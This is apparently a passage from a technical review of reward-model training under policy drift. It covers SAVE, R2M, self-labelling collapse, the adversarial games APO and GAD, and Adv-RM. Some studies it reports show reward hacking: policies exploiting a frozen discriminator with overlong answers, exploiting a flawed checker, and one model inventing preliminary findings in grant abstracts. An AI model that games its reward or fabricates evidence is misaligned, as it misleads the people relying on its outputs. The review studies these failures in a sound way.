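The first condition means that overoptimisation is already under way. The second is doubtful, because the loss contains only the model's own scores. In the length example, the straight line separates responses of 250 and 350 words around an anchor of 300 as cleanly as responses of 50 and 150 words around an anchor of 100. The loss is the same in both cases, but the scores are correct for the short responses and wrong by 100 and 300 points for the long ones. The game therefore describes what SAVE would do if its loss tracked true error, and the proof gives no reason to expect that it does.

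### How large is SAVE's effect?

The experiments started from a strong 3-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks. Two different policies supplied the responses.

| Training of the reward model | Responses from Qwen2.5-3B | Responses from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing preference pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
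| Highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| SAVE with the group's mean score as the anchor | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE without the filter | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The control, which was trained further on the existing pairs, used no policy outputs, so its result is the same in both columns. SAVE's best result is 1.3 points above the starting model and 0.9 above the control. With the smaller policy, SAVE's lead over the control is only 0.3 points.

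The comparison with a frozen policy is the most relevant to distribution shift, because it tests whether the reward model benefits from following a changing policy. The difference is 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B, and about two thirds of that comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. The reported percentages suggest that JudgeBench contained 350 pairs, in which case SAVE got 11 more of them right. Replacing GRPO with two other training algorithms lowered SAVE's average to 76.8 and 76.5, a change about as large as the difference from the frozen policy. For the smaller policy, every other threshold, learning rate and group size that the team tried gave between 76.4 and 76.6. The team reports one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so these results cannot establish that the improvement is real, though it may be.

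The group mean failed much more clearly. Using the average of the 16 scores as the anchor lowered performance by about 7 points. Unless all the scores are equal, some fall below their mean, so this version labels some responses as worse even when all of them are good. In one example from the paper, two correct answers to the same question scored 7.47 and 7.72, while the learned anchor was 5.38. SAVE labelled both as better, but an anchor at their mean would have labelled the first as worse.

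In the same example, the paper presents the two answers as the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in their group, so the group's mean was about two points above the anchor that was supposed to predict it. The anchor avoided a false distinction because its prediction was poor. As the value head becomes more accurate, its predictions should approach the group mean and may start to create such false distinctions.

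Tests of the policies are somewhat more encouraging. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged responses to two sets of open-ended prompts, and AlpacaEval's figures include a correction for length.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.0% | 31.9% |
| GRPO with the original reward model | 51.7% | 30.2% |
| GRPO while SAVE updates the reward model | 53.3% | 33.5% |
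| GRPO from the start with SAVE's final reward model | 54.2% | 33.9% |

The paper's main gain on Arena-Hard is 3.7 points over ordinary GRPO, from 30.2% to 33.9%. But ordinary GRPO made the policy worse than it was before training, so the gain over the untrained policy is only 2.0 points. The judge is also questionable, because AlpacaEval compares each response with one from GPT-5.2, and it is hard to believe that a 4-billion-parameter model matches GPT-5.2 in half of all cases.

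SAVE at least requires little extra compute, because it reuses responses that the policy has to generate anyway. It lengthened a training run from 26 hours to 29 and raised peak memory from 50 to 62 gigabytes.

### Reading the policy's internal states

The anchor in SAVE comes from the same scores that it divides, so the method adds no outside evidence about quality. R2M, a method from Beihang University and ByteDance, gives the reward model a new input, the policy's hidden states, which are the activations the policy computes while processing a response. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed that these states differ more between preferred and rejected responses than between responses with the same label, and that the difference grows in the deeper layers. They concluded that hidden states contain usable information about quality.

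An ordinary reward model condenses a response into one vector, $H$, and converts it to a score. R2M adds an attention module that uses $H$ to pick out relevant parts of the policy's hidden states, producing a second vector $\hat H$. The score then comes from a blend:

$$H_{\text{final}} = \omega(t)\,H + \big(1-\omega(t)\big)\,\hat H$$

The weight $\omega(t)$ starts at 1 and falls during training, so the reward model relies more and more on the hidden states. After each policy update, only the attention module and the final scoring layer are trained, which keeps the amount of computation low.

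R2M still relies on labels it makes itself. It treats the highest-scoring response in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, and adds a term that widens the gaps between scores. In SAVE's experiments, this kind of pairing gave no benefit, so any advantage would have to come from the hidden states.

Huang, Xia and colleagues tested this with several controls. The table shows win rates for policies trained with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt.

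| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own labels, no hidden states | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no retraining | 15.8% | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Self-labelling without hidden states helped slightly in dialogue but lowered scores on summaries by more than 8 points. R2M beat the frozen reward model on all three tasks, by 2.9 to 6.3 points. When random noise replaced the hidden states, the Llama policy scored only 25.4%, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%, even though the model received no new labels.

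The only outside comparison is less favourable. Wang, Wu and colleagues ran R2M with GRPO as a baseline for SAVE. On the dialogue benchmark, R2M improved Qwen2.5-3B by 1.1 points, compared with 3.1 in the original paper, and Qwen3-4B by 0.3. This wasn't an exact replication, because they used a different reward model and a stronger opponent, and had less reason to tune a rival method. Still, the smaller gains suggest that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the setup.

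The theory behind R2M does not show that it handles distribution shift either. Huang, Xia and colleagues derive two upper limits on the reward model's error, with $\gamma$ measuring how closely the blended representation matches an ideal one and $\Delta D$ measuring the shift:

$$\text{frozen: } C + L\,\Delta D \qquad\qquad \text{R2M: } \sqrt{1-\gamma}\;C + L\,\Delta D$$

The hidden states reduce only the first term. They don't change the part that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The proof also assumes that the hidden states help, since it requires $\gamma$ to be above zero.

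### Can the evaluator and the policy drift together?

In SAVE and R2M, the reward model learns from the policy's outputs while the policy learns from the reward model's scores. If both come to favour the same mistake, neither provides a signal that would correct the other. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that such a pair can collapse into shared shortcuts without outside grounding. They recommend either outside preference data or open competition between the two models, as in adversarial preference optimisation.

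The survey bases its warning mainly on *URPO*, in which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a single model to act as both policy and judge. They argue that the judge needs human preference data, because a model that relied only on its own verdicts could learn to exploit flaws in those verdicts. With that data, their model scored 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for a separately trained judge. This result supports the combined design, but it does not show what would happen without the human data.

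Better evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. Some methods reward a policy for giving the answer that most of its samples agree on. Suppose 60% of the samples give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one. The 60% earn a reward and the 30% earn nothing, so 90% of the rewards are incorrect. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) derives the general rule that when the majority is wrong, the error rate is the majority's share plus the correct answer's share. Stronger agreement on a mistake therefore makes the rewards worse. An agreement threshold of 50%, like the one in Reward Learning on Policy, would accept this example.

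*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed the process in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition problems so hard that almost all of the majority answers were wrong. Agreement between the model's samples rose until it was nearly complete while its accuracy fell to zero, so consistency alone would have suggested that training was going well. *Co-RL* (2026) also reports that long training on majority votes ends in collapse, and proposes using a varied group of models instead of one.

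These experiments had no separate reward model trained on human choices, so they probably overstate the danger for SAVE and R2M. There is also good evidence that a model's own labels can be useful. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on their own labels, without outside supervision. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with a reward model built this way matched, on average, one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. A capable model evidently learns a lot about human preferences before it sees any preference data. But the reward model was trained before the policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether the two drift when they learn together.

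Researchers have proposed several safeguards. Reward Learning on Policy keeps the human-labelled pairs in the training data, which limits how much the reward model can change on old responses. *PerSPL* (2026) calibrates the reward model's confidence on labelled pairs only, and restarts the model from random parameters each round so that mistakes don't accumulate. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines each new label with the labels the model gave the same pair in earlier rounds. *EvoRS* (2026) compares the effects of proposed changes to the reward system before adopting one. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), filtering self-made labels reduces the tendency to confirm existing mistakes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

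Outside checks address the problem more directly. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a model wrote programming tasks and solved them, and its reward for solving them depended on its own consistency. Accuracy stayed high when an external check screened the tasks and fell almost to zero without one. For image captions and image generation, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that only simple automatic checks on the policy's own outputs improved results in use. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) takes the reward from a model of a different family, which is less likely to make the same mistakes as the policy. But automatic checks rarely exist for open-ended requests, and a second model can have its own biases.

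SAVE uses none of these outside checks and includes no labelled pairs in its updates. Its main protections are a very low learning rate for the reward model and a short run of 320 steps. The benchmark scores show no sign of drift over that run, but the benchmarks use fixed responses, so they would probably miss errors that the reward model makes only on the policy's new outputs. A developer could check for drift by having people label a small random sample of the policy's current pairs. These labels wouldn't count as new annotation if they were kept out of training. At the earlier estimate of $1 each, 400 labels would measure the reward model's accuracy to within about 4.5 points. That is enough to detect a severe collapse, but confirming a gain as small as SAVE's would take many thousands of labels.

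## How does a min-max game between model and reward model work?

A developer can get labels on a policy's new responses without asking anyone to judge them. The developer collects exemplar responses, pairs each one with the policy's own response to the same prompt, and marks the exemplar as the winner. The developer knows the source of each response, so these labels require nothing beyond the exemplars and always cover the policy's latest outputs. Training then alternates between teaching the reward model to score exemplars above the policy's responses and teaching the policy to produce responses that score higher. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (APO) applied this idea to preference data.

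### From images to imitation

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, such as an image. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample $s$ is real. The two networks play a min-max game:

$$\min_G\;\max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

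For a fixed generator, the best discriminator estimates the probability that a sample $s$ is real as $D(s) = p_{\text{real}}(s)/(p_{\text{real}}(s) + p_G(s))$. If one kind of image makes up 20% of the real data and 80% of the generated data, the best estimate for it is 0.2, and the generator can gain by producing fewer images of that kind. When the two distributions match, the best estimate is 0.5 for every sample.

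Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied the game to behaviour in 2016. In adversarial imitation learning, a policy replaces the generator, and recordings of an expert replace the real data. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the usual loop: sample from the policy, train the discriminator to tell the policy's samples from the expert's, convert the discriminator's output to a reward, and update the policy by reinforcement learning. This suits language models because reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished response. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, adds that a standard way of inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour can be rewritten as a GAN.

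APO borrows its form from a variant called the Wasserstein GAN. In this variant, the discriminator outputs a score that can be any number, instead of a probability, and is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated samples. This requires a limit on how steeply the score can change. Otherwise, multiplying every score by ten would make the gap ten times as large without separating the samples any better.

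### The APO objective

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* defines the game as

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{exemplars}}[r(x,y)]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r) < \eta_2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) < \eta_1$$

The policy $\pi$ is trained to raise its average score, while the reward model $r$ is trained to lower that score relative to the exemplars' score. The policy is also subject to the usual limit on its distance from the reference model.

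The constraint on the reward model replaces the Wasserstein GAN's limit on steepness. $P$ is the probability that people prefer one response to another, and $Q_r$ is the probability that the reward model predicts through the Bradley–Terry model. If people choose a response 70% of the time and the reward model predicts 90%, the divergence for that pair is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.1)$, or about 0.15 nats. The constraint limits this divergence, so the reward model can widen the gap between exemplars and samples only while still predicting human choices, which ordinary adversarial imitation does not require.

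### The reward model's step

Three changes turn the constrained problem into a loss that a developer can minimise.

When the policy is held fixed, its constraint does not depend on the reward model and drops out. The remaining objective is to minimise the average score of the samples minus the average score of the exemplars.

The researchers then replace this difference with the Bradley–Terry ranking loss, treating each exemplar $y_e$ as the winner over a sampled response $y_s$. Both push the exemplar's score up and the sample's down, but the ranking loss pushes less as the exemplar's lead grows. At a lead of two points, its push is 12% as strong as that of the plain difference, which stays constant.

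Finally, the preference constraint becomes a penalty with weight $\beta_2$. The divergence separates into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r) = -H(P) - \mathbb{E}_P[\log Q_r]$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how divided people are and doesn't depend on the reward model. The other term is the ordinary ranking loss on the human-labelled pairs. The complete loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_e) - r(x,y_s)\big)\big] \;-\; \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

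The reward model's step is standard reward-model training on two sets of pairs, with a weight that balances them. The set of exemplars is usually much smaller than the set of human pairs, and the researchers found that $\beta_2$ had to be fairly large to prevent overfitting to the exemplars.

### One update with small numbers

The length example shows what the exemplar pairs add. In that example, quality peaks at 200 words, but the labels cover only lengths from 50 to 150. Let $u$ be the length in hundreds of words, and let the score be $r = a\,u - b\,u^2$. The straight line that fits the labels has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

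Suppose the policy now writes 300 words where the exemplar has 200. The exemplar leads by $-a + 5b$, which is −1, so the reward model has this pair the wrong way round. A human pair in which 150 words beat 50 has a lead of $a - 2b$, or 1. With $\beta_2 = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, one gradient step gives

$$a = 1 - 0.1\,(0.73 - 0.27) \approx 0.95, \qquad b = 0 + 0.1\,(5\times 0.73 - 2\times 0.27) \approx 0.31$$

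where 0.73 and 0.27 are the probabilities that the reward model gave to the wrong outcome in each pair.

| | Exemplar (200 words) against sample (300) | Human pair: 150 words against 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's lead before the update | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loss before | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Winner's lead after | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Loss after | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The reward model now ranks both pairs correctly, and its score peaks at 153 words instead of always rising with length. The peak is still at the wrong length, because these two pairs are consistent with a peak anywhere between 100 and 250 words.

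If the developer leaves out the human pair ($\beta_2 = 0$), two such steps are enough to make the reward model prefer 50 words to 150. The exemplar pair only requires that a 200-word response score higher than a 300-word one, and a reward model that favours short responses satisfies it.

### The full procedure

Each round of APO has two halves, and each half keeps the other model fixed:

1. The current policy writes several responses to every prompt that has an exemplar. Each response forms a pair with the exemplar, which counts as the winner.
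2. The reward model trains on these pairs together with the human-labelled pairs.
3. The policy writes several responses to a separate set of prompts, and the new reward model scores them.
4. The policy trains on the scored responses. The exemplars' average score does not depend on the policy, so this step is ordinary preference training, and any method that uses reward scores will do.

A short calculation shows where such a game leads without human pairs. Keep the plain difference in scores, turn the policy's constraint into the usual penalty $\beta$, and suppose the policy reaches its optimum $\pi^*_r$ for each reward model. This optimum is the reference model with its probabilities rescaled by reward, and its reward minus penalty comes to $\beta\log Z(x)$. The reward model's problem is then

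$$\min_r\;\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{exemplars}}[r(x,y)] \;=\; -\beta\,\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{exemplars}}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The best reward model is the one whose optimal policy makes the exemplars most probable. Supervised fine-tuning also aims to make the exemplars as probable as possible. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) reach this result through the gradient in *Escaping the Verifier*. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents the game as supervised fine-tuning with the added requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward model.

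The game therefore trains the policy to imitate the exemplars, as fine-tuning does, but less directly. In APO, only the human preference pairs can steer the policy toward anything else. The difference from fine-tuning may still matter, because fine-tuning adjusts the policy on text that someone else wrote, while in the game the reward model scores the policy's own text, including its typical mistakes.

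### The APO experiment

The 2023 experiments started from Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on instructions, and from a LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned the same way, which the researchers call Alpaca2. They split the HH training set into 20,000 prompts for the reward model and 66,000 for the policy, and used the human labels only for the first group.

To get exemplars for those 20,000 prompts, the researchers told GPT-4 to be helpful and harmless. Many of the prompts were red-teaming attempts, and about 5,000 requests failed because they broke OpenAI's content rules. The researchers filled these gaps with prewritten refusals. When GPT-4 refused curtly, they asked it to explain why. For about 1,700 prompts that still had no answer, they used the better of the two original HH responses.

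They compared rejection sampling, DPO and a ranking method called RRHF for the policy's step, each using four scored samples per prompt. RRHF imitates the best sample, as rejection sampling does, but also lowers the probability of any response that is more likely under the policy than a better one. DPO learned from pairs ranked by the reward model rather than by humans.

The scores below come from a separate reward model trained on the whole HH training set. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared responses against those of the original Alpaca2, with ties counted separately.

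| Training | Alpaca, score | Alpaca2, score | Alpaca2, wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.99 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the exemplars | 1.67 | 1.70 | – |
| Rejection sampling | 1.20 | 1.23 | 35.8% |
| Rejection sampling with APO | 1.25 | 1.27 | 36.4% |
| RRHF | 1.34 | 1.75 | 62.8% |
| RRHF with APO | 1.54 | 1.81 | 69.6% |
| DPO | 1.84 | 1.92 | 68.9% |
| DPO with APO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 74.2% |

APO improved every score, but its effect on rejection sampling was negligible because losses to Alpaca2 also rose, from 20.9% to 21.4%. With RRHF and DPO, wins rose by 5 to 7 points while losses stayed level or fell slightly. GPT-4 wrote most of the exemplars and also judged the results, so part of this gain could reflect a bias toward its own style. Human annotators who compared responses to 100 prompts also favoured the APO versions, but with so few prompts, a preference below about 60% could easily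 be due to chance.

Only rejection sampling went through three rounds, and the advantage it gained from APO grew with each round. The RRHF and DPO results come from a single round, in which the only model samples used to train the reward model came from the unaligned model. The best result, 74.2%, therefore involved one improved reward model and no repeated game.

### Why the human pairs and a fresh start matter

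The researchers also trained several variants of the reward model. Accuracy is the share of HH test pairs on which the model's prediction matches the human label. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's predicted probability of a choice and how often people make that choice.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Further training on the same human pairs | 63.5% | 0.041 |
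| APO, round 1 | 66.7% | 0.033 |
| APO, round 2 | 67.1% | 0.025 |
| APO, round 3 | 67.6% | 0.031 |
| Round 1 with the plain difference in scores | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| Round 1 without human pairs | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Same model updated in sequence, round 1 | 64.2% | 0.057 |
| Same model updated in sequence, round 2 | 63.6% | 0.087 |
| Same model updated in sequence, round 3 | 64.2% | 0.093 |

When the reward model was trained without the human pairs, its accuracy fell to 56.6%, not far above chance, and the researchers judged it too poor to train a policy. It had learned to recognise GPT-4's answers, which is a different task from choosing the better of two responses by Anthropic's models. A reward model can identify the prewritten refusals from their first few words, without assessing the quality of the response.

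Standard APO trains a new reward model from the base LLaMA model in each round. Continuing to train the previous round's reward model instead doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, and it made calibration worse each time. Repeated training on the same 20,000 human pairs probably caused some of this, since further training on those pairs alone doubled the calibration error.

The sequentially updated version had the highest policy score in round two but failed to align the policy in round three. Poor calibration alone cannot explain this failure, because rejection sampling uses only the order of the four scores, and an overconfident model can still rank responses correctly. The updated version must have misranked the policy's own responses. Its accuracy on the old human pairs evidently did not predict this failure, since it was 64.2%, higher than that of the reward model trained on human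 pairs alone.

### Did the reward model adapt to the policy?

The accuracy figures are weak evidence for the claim in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* that the reward model adapts to the policy's shifted outputs. Accuracy rose 4.5 points over three rounds, but 3.7 of those points came in the first round, before any preference training had shifted the policy. The second and third rounds, which came after that shift began, added 0.3 and 0.5 points, or about 16 and 23 of the 4,700 test pairs.

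Round one did cover a different shift, from the Anthropic models' responses in the human pairs to Alpaca's responses. But the test pairs also contain responses from Anthropic's models, so the accuracy figure cannot measure how well the reward model judges Alpaca's responses. Human labels on pairs of the current policy's outputs would test that directly.

A better explanation for the first-round gain is that the exemplars contain new information about what people like. The baseline reward model had 20,000 human pairs, and the APO reward model had the same pairs plus 20,000 exemplars, mostly from a much stronger model. Training on all 86,000 human pairs instead gave 72.3%, so the exemplars provided about 40% of the improvement that 66,000 more human comparisons gave. The exemplars are useful, but they are a form of additional supervision.

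Keeping the exemplars and changing only the losing responses would distinguish between the two explanations. The developer could pair each exemplar with an old HH response, or keep using round-one samples in rounds two and three. If accuracy on current outputs stayed the same, fresh samples would be unnecessary. The published ablations don't include either comparison.

Another limitation of exemplar pairs is that they never directly rank the policy's responses against one another, which policy training depends on. Both samples for a prompt lose to the exemplar, so the reward model has to infer which sample is better from which one looks more like an exemplar. This inference fails if the most obvious resemblance is in tone or format.

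The researchers checked whether the exemplars would be more useful for fine-tuning the policy directly. They conclude that APO makes better use of them, because RRHF and DPO reach higher scores than exemplar fine-tuning. Their results support this only for DPO. On Alpaca, exemplar fine-tuning scored 1.67, higher than RRHF with or without APO. On Alpaca2, RRHF scored slightly higher than exemplar fine-tuning under one scoring model and slightly lower under another.

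Even the DPO comparison leaves the main question open. Plain DPO also beat exemplar fine-tuning, and it used no exemplars. The comparison lacks a baseline in which the policy is fine-tuned on the exemplars and then trained by DPO with the ordinary reward model. That baseline would use the same data as APO, and a developer with 20,000 good responses would probably try it first.

### Better evidence from later games

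Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of APO. Several groups have since built similar games with stronger models, mostly without human preference pairs. Some of their experiments test more directly whether it helps to update the reward model during training.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters against a discriminator that compared their responses with GPT-5-Chat's. The method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), uses the same ranking loss as APO but updates both models at every step instead of once per round. As a control, they trained a discriminator on responses from the fine-tuned starting policy, then froze it. After about 300 steps, the policy trained against the frozen discriminator was exploiting it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. The policy with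 a co-trained discriminator did not collapse this way in about 2,400 steps. Both discriminators learned from the same exemplars, so extra supervision cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that updating the reward model prevents one severe form of overoptimisation.

Average quality improved much less. On a scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4o's reference answer, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning on the exemplars and 52.1 after GAD, while GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which checkpoint to report. The GAD model's responses averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat, so some of its lead could come from the judge favouring long answers. However, human annotators also preferred the GAD models to the fine-tuned ones in most comparisons.

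Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), a team at Meta, repeated the comparison in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and using three other models as judges. GAD beat exemplar fine-tuning in all six averages, by between 0.1 and 2.4 points. The team then changed only the discriminator's training data, drawing half of each batch from a pool of comparisons from roughly the last 16 steps instead of using only the policy's latest responses. This raised the averages by a further 1.0 to 2.0 points with no extra discriminator training. A discriminator trained only on the latest responses can lose its ability to detect mistakes that the policy has stopped making but could make again. Wolf and colleagues similarly found that pooling old and new comparisons worked best in iterated RLHF.

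The game helps less where quality is hard to judge. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GAD on competition mathematics as a baseline for their own method. GAD raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on one year's AIME problems from 24.2% to 27.5%. Their method reached 65.0%, but it used GPT-5.2 to write criteria for each problem and check the policy's solutions against them, which counts as new annotation. GAD may also have had little tuning, as is common for baselines. Still, a discriminator that immediately outputs a score can hardly distinguish a subtly flawed proof from a valid one.

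*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found the same division in bug fixing. A policy trained only against a discriminator of human fixes learned to make small edits, as people do, but did not fix more bugs. Every example shows a small edit directly but only implies that the fix is correct.

The game can teach correctness when the answer format leaves no room for style. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) withheld the answer checker from training and used a co-trained judge as the only reward in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, writing a small program containing an arithmetic expression that hits a target, and deriving a molecule's formula from a text code for its structure.

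| Task | Fine-tuning on exemplars | Reward from an exact checker | Game, smaller judge | Game, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) |
| Arithmetic expressions | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) |
| Molecular formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) |

With large judges, the game matched or beat training on the exact reward. A judge can score a near miss above a wild guess, so the policy can still learn when all its answers are wrong, whereas an exact checker gives every wrong answer zero. On molecular formulas, however, plain fine-tuning did best by a wide margin.

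Results conflict on whether a larger judge helps. Bou and colleagues found that larger judges worked better on these tasks, but doubling the discriminator's size slightly lowered GAD's scores. In open-ended chat, a larger discriminator may simply get better at separating the two sources by style, which would give the policy little useful feedback. Bou and colleagues also paused the judge's updates whenever its accuracy rose too high.

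Changing the reward during training creates its own problems. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports that constant discriminator updates destabilised training, and adopts a two-phase schedule that adapts how often the discriminator is updated. GAD needs a warm-up in which the policy and discriminator train together on the exemplars. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with fine-tuning alone. *AAPA* (2025) avoids the instability by using a fixed discriminator to compare the policy's responses with exemplars, but loses the protection of co-training.

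### When the policy catches up with the exemplars

Ma and colleagues prove what the game's ranking loss teaches an unrestricted reward model when there are no human pairs. If $\tau$ is the distribution of exemplars, the optimal score is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. The score is high for responses that are more typical of the exemplars than of the policy. Quality enters only through the choice of exemplars.

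Suppose the policy gives long B responses 80% of the time and short A responses 20% of the time, while the exemplars contain equal numbers of each. The optimal score for B is then lower than the score for A by $\ln 4$ (about 1.39 points). Training reduces the share of B, and the difference reaches zero at 50%. The game moves the policy back to a 50/50 split even if people prefer B and the policy was already better than the exemplars.

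At that point every response gets the same optimal score, and a real discriminator can only guess. Cai and colleagues observed that a critic judging single answers became close to random as the policy improved, so its rewards were mostly noise and training became unstable. They instead showed the critic both answers and let it declare a tie, which gave both sides a partial reward. The resulting method beat the best alternative without a checker by 13.7 points on an arithmetic puzzle, 8.2 on general mathematics and 19.1 on poetry. Ties keep training stable when the policy matches the exemplars, but they don't show it how to surpass them.

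This ceiling is harmless in multiplication, because a correct answer cannot be improved. Bou and colleagues saw their judge's accuracy fall towards 50% as the policy approached perfect accuracy. In chat, policies usually remain some way below the ceiling. The GAD discriminator in the Meta experiments still distinguished the policy's responses from GPT-5-Chat's 89% of the time on average.

APO's human pairs can help the policy improve beyond the exemplars, since they can favour a response that no exemplar resembles. But the exemplar pairs then counteract the human pairs, because each one assumes that the exemplar is better. If people would prefer the policy's response on half of the prompts, half of those labels are wrong. If human-written summaries of Reddit posts had served as exemplars for the policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained, 96% of the exemplar labels would have contradicted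 the labellers' preferences.

In the APO experiment, it was mostly safe to assume that the exemplars were better than the policy's responses, because Alpaca was far weaker than GPT-4. A developer training one of the strongest models has no better model to copy. People would have to write the exemplars, and their responses might be no better than the policy's. Lowering the weight of the exemplar pairs as the policy improves would reduce the harm, but someone would have to compare the policy's current responses with the exemplars to know when to do so.

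Resembling the exemplars can also become a goal in itself. In another experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for US medical research grants from only their titles. Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, so they could no longer tell them apart. The generated abstracts had come to include preliminary findings that supported their hypotheses. The model must have invented these findings, since it was given only a title. Funded proposals report preliminary findings, and the judge had no way to check whether the model's were real.

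Using exemplars only for what they reliably demonstrate avoids some of these problems. Damani and colleagues give a response zero reward if it fails an outside check. If it passes, its reward is the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is that a person wrote it. Bug-fixing accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, while the edits stayed as small as human ones. In a puzzle with a flawed checker, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Training on the checker alone led the policy to exploit the flaw. The discriminator gave such responses low scores because human solutions never contain the exploit.

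The same arrangement might work with a preference-trained reward model in place of the checker. The reward model would score quality, and the discriminator would penalise responses unlike those a person or a good model would write, which the reward model is most likely to score wrongly. APO combines both roles in a single score, so a poor response can still score well if it closely resembles the exemplars. Multiplying two separate scores would prevent that, though the policy could still exploit the reward model's errors on natural-looking text.

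## Does training on its own failures make a reward model reliable?

In *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, the policy supplies the losing responses, so the reward model's training data includes a mistake only after the policy has begun to make it. A developer can also search in advance for responses that the reward model overrates and add them to its training data as rejected responses.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed training a reward model on its own failures, under the name "adversarial reward functions". A policy in training tries anything that raises its score, while an ordinary reward function stays fixed. An adversarial reward function would search too, for cases that the policy rates highly but a person would label as low. Later versions compared this search to red-teaming and had people review the failures before adding them to the data. A thorough search might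 produce more cases than a developer could afford to have reviewed.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced the human reviewer with a second reward model.

### How Adv-RM finds and labels failures

Their method, Adv-RM, needs two reward models. In the simulated experiments, these learned from the same preference pairs in a different random order. A separate adversarial policy then trains by reinforcement learning to write responses that the first model scores high and the second scores low. The prompts stay the same, unlike in red-teaming with adversarially written prompts. The adversarial policy's reward is

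$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) \qquad \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that the first model gives to SFT responses to the same prompt. Responses below this threshold earn much less. Both models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12.

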